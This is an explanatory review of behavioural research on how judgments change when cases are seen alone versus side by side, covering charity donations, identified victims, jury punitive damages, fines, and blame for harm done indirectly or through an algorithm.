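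A second experiment, with 201 people, included two charities with the same 5% overhead. In separate evaluation, people offered $284 to the one that saved five lives and $316 to the one that saved two, but the difference was not significant. People who saw both offered $358 to the five-life charity and $60 to the other. Overhead still affected joint evaluation, where offers to the five-life charity fell to $241 when its overhead was 90%. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people mainly value saving lives but also dislike overhead for its own sake, although they can't rule out that people took high overhead as a sign of waste or corruption.

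Comparison helped less when the benefit was a reduction in carbon dioxide. People who saw only one charity again gave more if it had low overhead. Those who saw both gave $240 to the charity that cut 500 tons per $1,000 and $181 to the one that cut 200 tons, but the difference was not significant. Many people may not know how much an extra 300 tons of carbon dioxide matters, even when they can see which charity cuts more.

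Giving people a reference point can also change their judgment of a single charity. When Caviola and colleagues described a charity as saving "2 lives", people offered an average of $287. When the description was "two of every ten people at risk", the average was $224. The ratio made the number easier to judge, but donors still couldn't tell from it whether two lives for $1,000 was good value. A reference point like this could make people more sensitive to the share saved while leaving them just as unsure about the number.

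Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the first experiment with 250 British participants, half of whom read about charities that saved animals.

| Average donation | High overhead, 5 lives saved | Low overhead, 2 lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| **Human lives: separate evaluation** | £65 | £79 |
| **Human lives: joint evaluation** | £65 | £35 |
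| **Animal lives: separate evaluation** | £48 | £62 |
| **Animal lives: joint evaluation** | £59 | £41 |

The averages reversed for both kinds of charity, and the change between modes was clear. But the preference for low overhead in separate evaluation was weaker than Spiteri suggests. The reported p-value of 0.045 for human charities appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. For animal charities, neither preference was significant on a two-sided test.

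### One child or a group

Kogut and Ritov studied a case in which a larger number of victims seemed to attract less help. Their participants were students at the Hebrew University who had just earned 20 shekels in another experiment and could give real money to children with a life-threatening illness. The students saw the children's names, ages and pictures. The total cost of treatment was the same for one child as for a group.

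In the main comparison, 185 students saw one child, a group of seven, or both. Some who saw both could divide their money freely, while others could give to either the child or the group, but not both.

| Average donation in shekels | One child | Seven children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate evaluation** | 9.50 | 5.60 | |
| **Joint evaluation, free to give to both** | 2.45 | 3.04 | 5.49 |
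| **Joint evaluation, choice of one** | 2.29 | 5.29 | 7.58 |

The single child received significantly more money in separate evaluation, and the group received significantly more when students had to choose between them. When students could give to both, the difference was not significant, and 20 of the 37 donors split their money equally. So comparison removed the preference for the single child, but the preference reversed only when students also had to choose. Kogut and Ritov report that 43 of the 62 students in the choice condition preferred the group, but a third of the 62 gave nothing. Their figures imply that about 28 students gave to the group and 14 to the single child.

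Seeing both cases didn't increase donations to the group. Students who saw only the single child gave more, on average, than students who saw both cases gave to the child and the group combined. Comparing victims may therefore direct help towards larger numbers while reducing the total amount people give.

The difficulty of judging the number seven could explain why people gave no more to a group than to one child, but not why they gave less. Kogut and Ritov propose that one identified child arouses stronger emotion than a group does. They also tested whether people gave less to the group because each child's treatment cost less. In a follow-up with hypothetical donations and an equal cost per child, students still offered more for one child (39 shekels) than for eight (28).

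Later evidence casts doubt on the preference for a single victim. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) used 2,003 Americans to repeat a closely related study by Kogut and Ritov. People were almost equally willing to contribute for one victim and for eight, whether or not they saw identifying details. The replication did not test joint evaluation, but Erlandsson did, comparing one identified patient with three unidentified ones.

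| Average rating | One identified patient | Three unidentified patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Children with cancer: separate evaluation** | 80 | 80 |
| **Children with cancer: joint evaluation** | 63 | 87 |
| **Adults with COVID-19: separate evaluation** | 56 | 60 |
| **Adults with COVID-19: joint evaluation** | 49 | 77 |

When people compared the projects, they clearly favoured the larger number, with only 13% in each study choosing the single patient. But neither study found a significant preference for the single patient in separate ratings, so neither showed a reversal. This is the opposite of the dinnerware replication, where only the preference in separate evaluation held up.

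People who compare projects don't always favour the one that helps more patients. Erlandsson also described one project that would treat four patients immediately and another that would treat six patients a year later. When people saw only one project, the ratings for the two were almost identical (69 and 70). People who saw both rated the immediate project higher (80 against 71), and 80% of those who had to choose picked it. The delay, like the number of patients, seems to have mattered much more when people could compare projects.

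## Outrage measured against cases of the same kind: punitive damages

Students thought a $45 scarf was a more generous present than a $55 coat because they compared each item with others of its kind. People may do something similar when they decide how angry to be about a wrong. Much of the evidence comes from research on *punitive damages*, which juries in American civil cases can order a defendant to pay, on top of compensating the victim, to punish bad conduct and deter others. Jurors typically see only one case, and lawyers are not allowed to tell them what other juries have awarded.

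This research builds on *norm theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. On their account, people judge whether something is normal by comparing it with similar examples that it brings to mind, rather than with a standard they fixed in advance.

In *category-bound normalization*, people judge a case by comparing it with others of its own kind, so their judgments don't reflect differences between kinds. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) illustrate this in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* by asking whether an eagle is large and whether a cabin is small. Most people would answer yes to both, although a cabin is much bigger than an eagle, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings, even though neither question mentions those categories.

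People also judge a harm against others of its kind. Most would call a six-year-old's burns severe if his pyjamas caught fire and he spent weeks in hospital, and an elderly woman's sprained ankle mild if she slipped in the bath. The burns still seem worse when someone compares the two cases, because people judge both against other injuries. They judge a fall in the dolphin population against other damage to wildlife, so when they call it "severe", we learn little about how they would compare it with the child's burns.

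This is mostly harmless with words like "large" and "severe", since nobody who calls an eagle large thinks it is as big as a cabin. But Sunstein and colleagues argue that emotions work the same way, and that punishments depend on those emotions. They imagine a guest at a formal dinner who pushes his plate away in disgust and mutters an insult about the hostess. The other guests might feel more indignant about this than about a public official's misconduct, even though they would all agree that the official did far more harm.

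Poor evaluability can't fully explain such a reaction, since the guests may know exactly how bad each act is for its kind.

### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about dollars

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, studied how people set awards when all the cases are of one kind. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) gives a less technical account of the same study. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each person ten short cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury. In every case the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely to punish it, both on a scale from 0 to 6, while a third set punitive damages in dollars.

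People largely agreed about punishment. The average ratings of groups that differed in sex, ethnicity, income, age or education typically had a correlation of 0.99. Women were slightly harsher than men but ranked the cases in almost the same order.

The researchers then simulated juries by drawing random sets of 12 answers and treating each set's median as the verdict. They did this twice for every case, with different juries, and checked how well the two sets of verdicts matched.

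| What the jury decided | Correlation between sets of 12-person juries | Correlation between sets of 30-person juries |
|---|---|---|
| **Outrageousness, 0 to 6** | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| **Severity of punishment, 0 to 6** | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| **Punitive damages in dollars** | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In the case with the largest median award, $2 million, 95% of the simulated verdicts fell between $500,000 and $15 million. The dollar awards were so erratic that 12 people's punishment ratings predicted the whole sample's median awards better (0.77) than 12 people's own dollar awards did (0.69).

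Psychologists know this pattern from experiments on loudness and brightness. If the experimenter tells people to call one tone 10, they roughly agree on the numbers for other tones. Without such a reference number, or *modulus*, one person may score two tones 10 and 2 while another scores them 40 and 8. Both think the first tone is five times as loud as the second, but their numbers differ by a factor of four. Jurors have no modulus either, and the sums they can name have no upper limit. People have no shared rule for turning a moral judgment into dollars or years in prison, which Sunstein and colleagues later called the *translation problem*.

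They summarize the process in a formula:

Punishment ($) = outrageousness of behaviour × severity of harm × translation factor

The first two terms give the strength of the desire to punish, and the third, the translation factor, is the juror's own rate for converting that desire into dollars. Varying the cases helped to separate the terms. When the customer suffered a worse injury, people found the company's behaviour no more outrageous, but the average award rose from $727,599 to $1,171,251. Awards against large companies were almost twice those against medium-sized ones ($1,009,994 against $526,398), although company size had no significant effect on ratings of outrage or punishment. Company size seems to affect awards through the translation factor, because people think a rich company has to pay more to be punished equally.

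The formula predicted the awards for the 28 versions of the cases quite accurately, using severity ratings from a small group of Princeton students who didn't know how the harm had happened. But all these cases involved injuries from products, so the agreement about outrage might not extend to other kinds of cases, such as discrimination.

Two juries with the same moral views can therefore produce a pair of awards that both would reject. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

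| | Outrageousness × severity | Jury's translation factor | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A, before one jury** | 5 × 4 = 20 | $50,000 | $1 million |
| **Case B, before another jury** | 5 × 2 = 10 | $500,000 | $5 million |

Both juries would say that case A deserves twice the punishment, but the defendant in case B pays five times as much.

Discussion among jurors doesn't solve this. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024), a retrospective on Sunstein's work with Kahneman, describes a later experiment in which about 3,000 people deliberated in groups of six. In 27% of cases, the group's dollar verdict was at least as high as the highest sum any member had favoured beforehand. One jury whose members had favoured between $200,000 and $10 million agreed on $50 million. When groups gave punishment ratings instead, discussion made harsh verdicts harsher and lenient ones more lenient.

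The difficulty of translating outrage into dollars mostly adds noise, which shrinks when researchers take the median of many people's awards. Judging a case against others of its kind should push most people's awards in the same direction, so its effect should also appear in the medians.

### A poisoned child and a thousand repainted cars

To look for normalization, Sunstein and colleagues asked 1,035 jury-eligible residents of Travis County to judge problems from different categories. Some were public causes. One pair matched skin cancer among farm workers with pollution in dolphins' breeding grounds. Another matched research on a bone marrow cancer in the elderly with protecting coral reefs from cyanide fishing, and a third matched lead paint in poor neighbourhoods with ivory poaching.

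Each person first judged one cause alone, either by naming the most they would give or by rating, from 0 to 6, how satisfying it would be to contribute. They then saw the other cause, said whether they would give more, less or the same to it, and judged it on the same scale. When judged alone, dolphins may seem especially worth saving among threatened animals, while skin cancer in farm workers may seem a fairly ordinary health problem. But people who compare the two have to consider whether human health matters more than wildlife. Support for the human causes was much higher when people had just judged an environmental one. Support for the environmental causes stayed about the same or fell slightly when those came second.

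The legal cases followed the same design:

| | Physical injury | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair A** | A child swallows allergy pills from a bottle wrongly labelled childproof | A carmaker sells 1,000 repainted cars as new to a leasing company |
| **Pair B** | A surgeon ignores standard safety rules and injures a patient | A distributor breaks a contract and damages a supplier's business |
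| **Pair C** | A car's defective steering injures the driver | A trustee manipulates a trust to enrich a favoured client |

Each description was about 200 words long. The defendant was always a large company with annual profits of around $150 million, and the victim had already won $500,000 in compensation. In the first pair, both companies had also written damning memos. The drug company called the rule on safety caps stupid and unnecessary, and the carmaker's managers thought that their customer wouldn't dare sue. A third of the participants rated from 0 to 8 how severely to punish the company, and the rest named a sum in dollars.

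The median award for an injury case, averaged over the three cases, was $1 million when people judged the case alone and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. The median rose in all three injury cases, while none of the three financial cases changed significantly. The punishment ratings showed a similar pattern. The effect of comparison differed between the two kinds of problem for both legal cases and public causes, and for both ratings and dollars (p < 0.001 each time).

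Sunstein and colleagues call any shift of this kind a "judgment reversal", even if the cases keep the same ranking. The higher awards show that people gave more weight to physical injury when they had a financial case to compare it with, but that alone does not establish a joint-separate reversal.

The dollar results matter to their argument because dollars, unlike words such as "severe", are supposed to mean the same thing in every case. Someone can reasonably call an eagle large and a cabin small, but would be wrong to say that the eagle is longer in centimetres. The earlier study gives some reason to doubt that dollars work like centimetres. Jurors don't agree on how much outrage a dollar stands for, so a person who has just awarded $1 million over repainted cars might use that figure as a modulus. They could then award $2 million for the poisoned child just to show that the child's case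 was worse, without feeling any angrier than if they had seen it alone. The ratings don't rule this out, since a person can also use their first rating as a reference point for the second.

### Would any second case have the same effect?

The comparison case in this experiment always belonged to a different category. Before giving their second award, people also answered a direct question about which company deserved more punishment. The injury awards could therefore have risen for several reasons.

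Awards in the financial case didn't rise when it came second, so people weren't simply getting harsher as they went along. But a serious case may look worse after any milder one. Sunstein and colleagues didn't test this, which would have required another group to judge the poisoned child after a different injury case that seemed about as bad as the repainted cars. If that group's awards rose just as much, the difference in category would not be the cause.

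Two other experiments offer a rough substitute, but they support different conclusions. In the 899-person study, each participant judged one injury case alone and then nine more. Seeing other injury cases made the serious ones seem more serious and the mild ones milder. This suggests that the awards in the later experiment might have risen somewhat even if participants had compared the injury with another injury.

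The cases of Louis C.K. and Harvey Weinstein were also of the same kind, but judging C.K. first hardly raised the punishment people recommended for Weinstein. An award that more than doubles looks like a large effect by comparison. But the two results are hard to compare, because Weinstein's score was already high on a scale that stopped at 10, while a sum of money has no upper limit.

It is also unclear why the awards in the financial cases didn't fall. Sunstein and colleagues point to Amos Tversky's research on judgments of similarity, which found that people see a bigger difference when they compare China with North Korea than when they compare North Korea with China, because a contrast seems greater when the more prominent item is the subject. Comparing an injury with fraud would therefore raise the award for the injury more than comparing fraud with an injury would lower the award for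 the fraud. People may also be reluctant to downplay harm. After punishing a company for poisoning a child, they may not want to seem to excuse another company for fraud.

Sunstein's 2024 retrospective repeats the claim that outrage is specific to a category but adds no new data on this point. The evidence that people judge punishment relative to cases of the same category therefore depends heavily on one experiment. That experiment was large and gave consistent results across ratings, dollars and public causes, but it can't show how much of the effect was due to the categories.

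### Actual verdicts

The *Stanford Law Review* published *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* in 2002, along with three commentaries and a reply. Theodore Eisenberg, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Martin Wells wrote one of the commentaries, *Reconciling experimental incoherence with real-world coherence in punitive damages*. They accepted the experimental results but found them hard to match with what happens in real courts. They asked why the legal system wasn't close to collapse if legal judgments were as incoherent as the experiment implied. Juries rarely award punitive damages and generally reserve them for intentional misconduct, and the size of the award is strongly related to the victim's compensation. They suggest that legal systems have found ways to manage the limits of human judgment.

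In *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* (2002), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues replied that awards can be predictable without being coherent. Compensation is typically larger in commercial fraud cases than in injury cases. If juries start from it when setting punitive damages, fraud will predictably draw larger punitive awards, regardless of which conduct is more outrageous. Jurors might reject that pattern if they saw it. The experiment fixed compensation at $500,000 in every case, which removed this influence, so it may understate how much real awards favour the victims of financial wrongs.

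They also questioned how predictable the awards are. In the studies that Eisenberg and his co-authors relied on, compensation explained 46% to 47% of the variation in punitive damages, but only after the researchers converted the awards to logarithms. On a base-10 scale, $10,000 becomes 4 and $1 million becomes 6, so the range looks narrower than it is in the dollars a defendant has to pay.

Eisenberg and his co-authors also tested the theory on real verdicts by comparing judges with juries. Judges see many kinds of case, so they might compare an injury with frauds as well as with other injuries. If so, their punitive awards should be larger relative to compensation in bodily-injury cases than in other cases, while juries should show little difference between the two. According to the reply, the verdicts fitted these predictions, and Eisenberg and his co-authors called the support "modest".

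Sunstein and colleagues thought the support was stronger than that because the test was so crude. Compensation reflects the harm but not how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was. And the cases without bodily injury included sexual harassment and racial discrimination, which people may take as seriously as an injury. But Sunstein and colleagues doubted that judges spontaneously compare cases across categories. If judges don't, something else must explain why their awards differed from those of juries, and the verdicts support the theory less.

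In a later study of thousands of trials, drawn from three data sets over ten years, Eisenberg and Wells and their co-authors found that judges and juries awarded punitive damages in about the same ratio to compensation. Juries awarded them more often than judges in cases of financial injury, but less often in cases of bodily injury. This would make sense if juries normalize more than judges do, but it could also reflect which disputes come before each, since judges and juries don't decide the same cases.

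Exxon, which had an interest in the answer, funded the 899-person study but was not responsible for the analysis. It had also paid for the survey on drowning birds. The Supreme Court later cut the punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* spill from $2.5 billion to $500 million, partly out of concern that juries were unpredictable. Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010), in *Variability in Punitive Damages*, argue that evidence from actual verdicts doesn't support that concern.

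The law professor Mark Kelman, in *Problematic perhaps, but not irrational*, agreed that people evaluate an outcome differently depending on what else they have in view. But Sunstein and colleagues report that he didn't think a wide view was always best, and one of his examples was a parent responding to a child's misbehaviour. Presumably a parent can respond well to a lie about homework without comparing it to a serious crime. They report that Kelman also thought treating similar cases alike was only one aim of punishment, and that it might be worth giving up some consistency to avoid penalties that are too harsh or too lenient. Sunstein and colleagues accepted most of this, and had themselves said that an incoherent system could be better than a coherent but unjust one.

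### Fines for wild birds and unsafe workplaces

Legislators may produce the same sort of pattern when they set fines for a whole category of offences at a time. Sunstein and colleagues collected the maximum civil penalties in several areas of American federal law. These are some of the figures from 2001:

| Violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Workplace safety: serious | $7,000 |
| Workplace safety: not serious | $7,000 |
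| Workplace safety: repeated | $70,000 |
| Importing wild birds despite a ban | $25,000 |
| Breaking the law protecting African elephants | $5,000 |
| Breaking the law protecting bald eagles | $5,000 |

They doubt that the public would approve of a system in which the fine for illegally importing a bird can be more than three times the fine for seriously endangering workers. They attribute such differences mainly to the translation problem. Each committee or agency picks its own dollar scale, and nobody is responsible for comparing the scales. So even if the fines are incoherent, they are only indirect evidence that people normalize outrage.

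The figures also don't fully match Sunstein and colleagues' description. Serious and non-serious safety violations carry the same maximum penalty, although they describe the penalties within each area as sensible. Wildlife penalties are not systematically higher than those for workplace safety, contrary to their claim. The maximum for harming elephants is lower than for a single safety violation, and the maximum for repeated safety violations is almost three times that for importing birds.

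In the third commentary, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese objected to drawing any conclusions from maximum penalties. By Sunstein and colleagues' account, he argued that an employer may face further penalties under state law, while someone who harms a bird may not, and that the government may enforce one law regularly and another hardly ever. Sunstein and colleagues agreed that these differences matter but thought it implausible that anyone had considered them when setting the penalties. They may well be right, but only data on the fines offenders actually pay would show how incoherent the system is in practice.

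### Proposed reforms

One remedy would be to show jurors cases from other categories. Sunstein and colleagues reject this because jurors couldn't absorb a full range of cases, and any small selection would be arbitrary and open to manipulation. The death of buffaloes seems minor next to the death of people but serious next to damage to plants, so a lawyer who could choose the comparison could push the award up or down. Similarly, how harmful an AI response seems to a rater may depend on which response appears beside it.

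They prefer to give judges more power to correct awards that look wrong compared with awards in other kinds of cases. American federal judges can reduce a jury's award, but the courts have interpreted the constitutional right to a jury trial as forbidding them to increase it. A more radical option is a commission that would review civil penalties across the government and correct the worst anomalies.

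Any such commission would struggle to agree on a complete ranking. Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court justice who had helped write the federal sentencing guidelines, said that the drafters never managed to put the whole system on a rational basis. He suggested that anyone who doubted the difficulty try ranking all crimes by how much punishment they deserve, then see whether their friends' lists matched.

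Using the same method for every case doesn't guarantee sensible results either. The Texas wildlife department scores each species on eight criteria, such as scarcity and ecological role, and uses the totals to calculate what the animal is worth. In the list that Sunstein and colleagues reproduce, a whooping crane is worth $7,100.50 and an elk $1.

Many economists have a more basic objection. They think punitive damages should deter wrongdoing and have nothing to do with outrage. On the standard economic view, total damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the wrongdoer is held liable. A company that causes $500,000 of harm and has a 50% chance of escaping liability should pay $1 million in total, half of it as punitive damages. But Sunstein reports an experiment in which telling people the chance of detection did not change the awards they chose. In another, a strong majority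 rejected a judge's decision to lower a penalty on the grounds that the offence was easy to detect. If deterrence is the goal, making people's outrage more coherent would not produce the right penalties.

For those who do want awards to reflect public outrage, *Assessing Punitive Damages* proposes a method that doesn't require jurors to translate outrage into dollars. Jurors would rate how severely to punish the defendant on a scale with fixed ends, and the court would convert the rating into dollars with a formula based on a large survey. In a test on the 899-person data, simulated juries that named dollar amounts typically missed the public's median award by more than twice as much as those that used ratings and the formula.

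Converting punishment ratings into dollars would make awards more predictable, but it wouldn't remove the effect of judging cases alone. In the later experiment, people also gave injuries higher punishment ratings when they compared them with a financial case, and the conversion would carry that difference into the awards.

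## Harm done through someone else

The companies in those lawsuits had done the harm themselves. People may judge a company less harshly when it leaves the harmful part to someone else. In 2005 the drug company Merck sold two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation. Ovation raised the price, and some patients' monthly costs went from $160 to $1,100. Merck kept manufacturing the drugs and probably foresaw the increase.

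*Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) describes a series of experiments based on this case. They concern *indirect agency*, which means causing harm through another person or organisation. In his obedience experiments of the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had found that people were more willing to give a stranger electric shocks if they could tell someone else to do it. Paharia and colleagues studied how observers judge such acts. They predicted that people would be lenient when they judged an indirect act alone, and that seeing it next to a direct act would reduce or remove the leniency.

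### Three companies that sold the problem

In each of the first three experiments, a company either did something harmful itself or sold an asset to a lesser-known company, which then did something worse.

| | Direct version | Indirect version |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancer drug** (150 people) | The company raises the price of a pill from $3 to $9 | The company sells the rights, and the buyer raises the price to $15 |
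| **Toxic land** (165 people) | The developer does 40% of the clean-up, then builds and sells homes | The developer sells the land, and the buyer builds and sells homes with no clean-up |
| **Coal plant** (69 people) | The company halves its pollution controls, and pollution rises by 25% | The company sells the plant, and the buyer cuts the controls by 75%, so pollution rises by 75% |

Some people read only one version and rated how unethical the original company's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. Others read both and rated which was more unethical on a scale from -5 (the direct version is much worse) to 5 (the indirect version is much worse).

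| | Direct, judged alone | Indirect, judged alone | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancer drug** | 6.85 | 5.05 | 0.94 |
| **Toxic land** | 7.09 | 5.80 | 1.17 |
| **Coal plant** | 6.92 | 5.21 | 2.81 |

All three experiments produced a joint-separate reversal, with significant differences in both separate and side-by-side judgments. The side-by-side result for the coal plant comes from only 21 people, but it was the clearest of the three.

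The cause of the reversals is less clear. Paharia and colleagues made the indirect act more harmful so that the amount of harm and the indirectness would favor opposite judgments. People who compared the versions may have stopped excusing the company for acting indirectly, or they may have excused it just as much but noticed that $15 is a lot more than $9. Evaluability predicts the second explanation, since someone who reads only about the sale doesn't know what the company would have charged if it had kept the drug.

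The versions differed in other ways too. The drug company made $12 million when it sold the rights but $10 million when it raised the price itself, so it may also have looked greedier in the indirect version. The developer who did part of the clean-up spent $12 million to raise the land's value by $4 million, which could look like a reasonable effort next to a developer who did nothing.

The response scale also changed with the evaluation mode. Paharia and colleagues say this made their test more conservative, because they needed significant results in opposite directions and not just a change in the size of the gap. Such results are good evidence that the rankings reversed, but they don't show that the comparison caused the reversal. People who have to say which of two acts is worse may look for a difference they can easily defend, such as a higher price or more pollution.

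### When the harm is equal

Two further experiments used the drug case but kept the harm the same, with the price always rising to $9. Everyone used the 1-to-10 scale. There were four versions:

- The company raises the price itself.
- The company sells the rights, and the buyer raises the price.
- The company sells the rights, knowing that the buyer will raise the price.
- The company keeps the profits and pays another firm $100,000 to sell the drug at $9 under that firm's name.

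In the last version, the company both knows about the increase and controls it. In Experiment 2A, 518 people in Kentucky each rated one version. In Experiment 2B, 43 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rated all four.

| Average rating of the company | Separate evaluation (2A) | Joint evaluation (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Raises the price itself** | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| **Sells the rights** | 5.85 | 4.56 |
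| **Sells the rights, knowing the price will rise** | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| **Pays another firm to sell at the higher price** | 6.62 | 5.76 |

The separate ratings suggest that people are lenient towards the company that sells only partly because it may not have known what the buyer would do. Even when the other firm was just following a contract, people rated the company 0.83 points less unethical than if it had raised the price itself (p = 0.03). In joint evaluation, that gap was only 0.16 points and not significant. Paharia and colleagues conclude that people who can compare the acts are lenient towards an indirect one only if it suggests that the company knew less or had less control.

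But 43 people are too few to show that the leniency disappeared. The significant gaps in 2B have margins of error of about 0.7 to 0.8 points. If the gap of 0.16 is about as uncertain, the true gap could be as large as 0.9, which is more than the gap in separate evaluation. The samples also differed, since one was an online panel with an average age of 44 and the other was people in Cambridge, averaging 28, who took part for a candy bar.

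The two experiments also help to explain the original reversal. When the descriptions didn't mention what the company knew, people who judged one version rated the sale 1.60 points less unethical than the direct increase. People who saw all four versions still rated it 1.36 points less unethical, so most of the leniency remained under comparison when the harm was equal. This suggests that judgments reversed in the first drug experiment mainly because comparison led people to give more weight to the $15 price.

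The people in 2B could see that two of the descriptions mentioned what the company knew or controlled, so they might have inferred that the company in the plain version knew nothing about the increase. That would have made them more lenient towards the plain sale than if they had compared it only with the direct version.

### Why didn't the company do it directly?

Paharia and colleagues propose that people who see only the indirect act don't think about why the company chose it. Companies sell things all the time, so someone who reads that a company sold a drug has no particular reason to be suspicious. Seeing the direct alternative might make the person wonder why the company didn't raise the price itself, and one answer is that it wanted to avoid blame.

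Experiment 3, with 142 people, tested this by supplying the motive. Everyone in the two indirect groups read that the company knew the price would rise. They also read that it might have sold the drug to avoid bad press, and rated how much that motive had influenced the decision to sell. One group did this before rating the company's ethics and the other did it afterwards.

| | How unethical, from 1 to 10 |
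|---|---|
| **Direct price increase** | 6.36 |
| **Indirect, motive mentioned before the rating** | 5.42 |
| **Indirect, motive mentioned after the rating** | 4.40 |

Mentioning the motive first removed about half of the gap between the direct and indirect versions. The group that read about it afterwards rated its influence almost as high as the group that read about it first (5.98 against 6.60 out of 10, not a significant difference). So people readily believed in the motive when someone suggested it, but apparently hadn't given it much weight on their own.

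This supports the first half of the explanation, that people who judge the indirect act alone tend to overlook the motive. The second half, that a comparison brings the motive to mind, is untested because nobody in Experiment 3 saw two cases. The earlier experiments could easily have tested it by asking people why they thought the company had sold the drug and checking whether those who also read the direct version gave more cynical answers. Experiment 3 also had no group that read about a bad motive for the direct increase, so it does not rule out that any company would look worse after a researcher suggests it was trying to protect its reputation.

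*Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that thinking about the direct alternative makes an indirect act look worse. Participants read about a man who gets someone else to carry out an attack. In one study, with 384 people, participants blamed him more if they thought he would have done it himself had the other person refused. But this is only a correlation, and people who already think badly of the man may be more willing to believe that he would have done it himself.

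### Hiring an underpaid cleaner

Experiment 4 used the same scale in both modes. The 743 participants imagined hiring someone to clean their house in an area where a worker needed about $8 an hour to stay out of poverty. They could hire a cleaner directly for $7 an hour or pay a firm called Super Cleaners $6.50 an hour. They rated how likely they would be to do so, from 0 to 10.

| | Hire directly for $7 | Hire through the firm for $6.50 |
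|---|---|---|
| **Separate evaluation** | 3.05 | 3.61 |
| **Joint evaluation** | 3.92 | 3.44 |

The preference for the firm in separate evaluation was not quite significant (p = 0.06), while the opposite preference in joint evaluation was (p < 0.04), so the case for a full reversal is somewhat weak. But the evidence that the evaluation mode changed the gap is stronger than one would expect from the p-value of 0.06. Hsee's test for such a change gives a t of roughly 2.6 to 2.8 when applied to the published figures. Since the scale was the same throughout, this is the best evidence in the paper that comparison itself affects how people respond to indirect harm.

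The averages don't fit the explanation about motives very well, though. If comparison made people suspicious of the indirect option, they should have become less willing to hire through the firm, but their willingness fell only slightly, from 3.61 to 3.44. Their willingness to hire directly rose more, from 3.05 to 3.92. A $7 wage looks bad next to the $8 a worker needs, but better next to $6.50. Paharia and colleagues say that people in joint evaluation paid more attention to the consequences, which is closer to this reading.

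Participants also weren't rating how ethical the options were. Some may have preferred a firm because it seemed more reliable or was 50 cents cheaper. These reasons applied in both modes, but they make it hard to tell how much of the preference for the firm in separate evaluation came from moral leniency.

In a cleaner experiment, the harm and the profits would be equal, all participants would be told what the company knew, and the rating scale would be the same whether they saw one version or two. Joint evaluation would also need far more than 43 people. Paharia and colleagues came closest with 2A and 2B, but they ran the two modes as separate experiments on different populations.

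### Is the leniency a mistake?

These experiments seem to have no published replication. Some related studies find leniency towards indirect harm, but they cast doubt on whether comparing cases removes it.

In *The preference for indirect harm* (2002), Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron had people compare two ways of causing the same harm. Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated part of this work with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (2021). In one scenario, the person in charge of a liver transplant waiting list breaks the rules to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next liver, either by lowering the patient's priority score by 20 points or by raising everyone else's by 20 points. The patient ends up in the same place on the list either way, but both samples tended to judge lowering the patient's score as more wrong.

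The effects were between 0.24 and 0.55 standard deviations, depending on the sample and the scenario, compared with 0.70 in the original study. These participants saw both options together and still preferred the indirect one, even though the harm was equal. The scenarios didn't involve a second person, so they don't test indirect agency in the sense used by Paharia and colleagues, who explicitly set aside this sort of physical or causal indirectness. Still, the results make it less safe to assume that people dismiss indirectness once they can compare.

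Evidence from politics is closer to the experiment in which a company controlled the firm it hired. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* studies blame when legislators hand a decision to an agency. In its experiments, people blamed someone who delegated a decision less than someone who brought about the outcome directly, even when the intermediary was effectively powerless to change the outcome. This supports the finding that a lack of control can't fully explain the leniency.

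Paharia and colleagues call the leniency a bias and see the results as support for dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick emotional judgments from slower reasoning. They accept that joint evaluation isn't automatically better, since it could lead people to overweight whatever is easiest to compare. But they argue that they had ruled out the two most plausible justifications for the leniency, a lack of knowledge and a lack of control, and that it depends largely on overlooking the motive. However, Experiment 2A ruled out these justifications only for the leniency that remained when participants were told about the company's knowledge and control. Telling them removed about half of the original gap. In the first three experiments, nobody was told what the company knew, so some of the leniency there may have been reasonable.

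Paharia and colleagues point out that American law does not treat a mobster more leniently for hiring a hit man, and suggest that juries might. Cheung and colleagues found some support for that suggestion. In their first study, 90 British people read about a man, Adam, who told another man, Ben, to attack a woman, who then died. They assigned Ben about 54% of the blame and Adam 46%.

The difference in blame between Adam and Ben was much smaller when Adam had ordered a killing than when he had ordered a beating that went too far. In a later study with 136 people, participants blamed Adam less than Ben if Adam had told Ben to "rough up" the victim, but there was no significant difference if he had told Ben to kill her. In the study with 384 people, the difference was smaller when Adam intended to kill, but it did not disappear. Participants in these studies compared two people involved in the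 same crime, but never compared a killing through a hit man with one that the instigator carried out himself.

### Harm delegated to AI

No experiment on harm delegated to AI seems to have compared judging cases alone with judging them side by side, but some studies provide evidence about one mode or the other.

In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each person then decided whether another participant's pay would depend on the decision-maker's own answers or on a delegate's. For some the delegate was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. They set separate amounts for success and failure, with and without delegation, and entered all four on one screen.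 They therefore judged direct and delegated failures side by side, with the harm held equal.

| Average reward after a failure | Used their own answers | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegate is a person** | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| **Delegate is an algorithm** | €0.85 | €1.30 |

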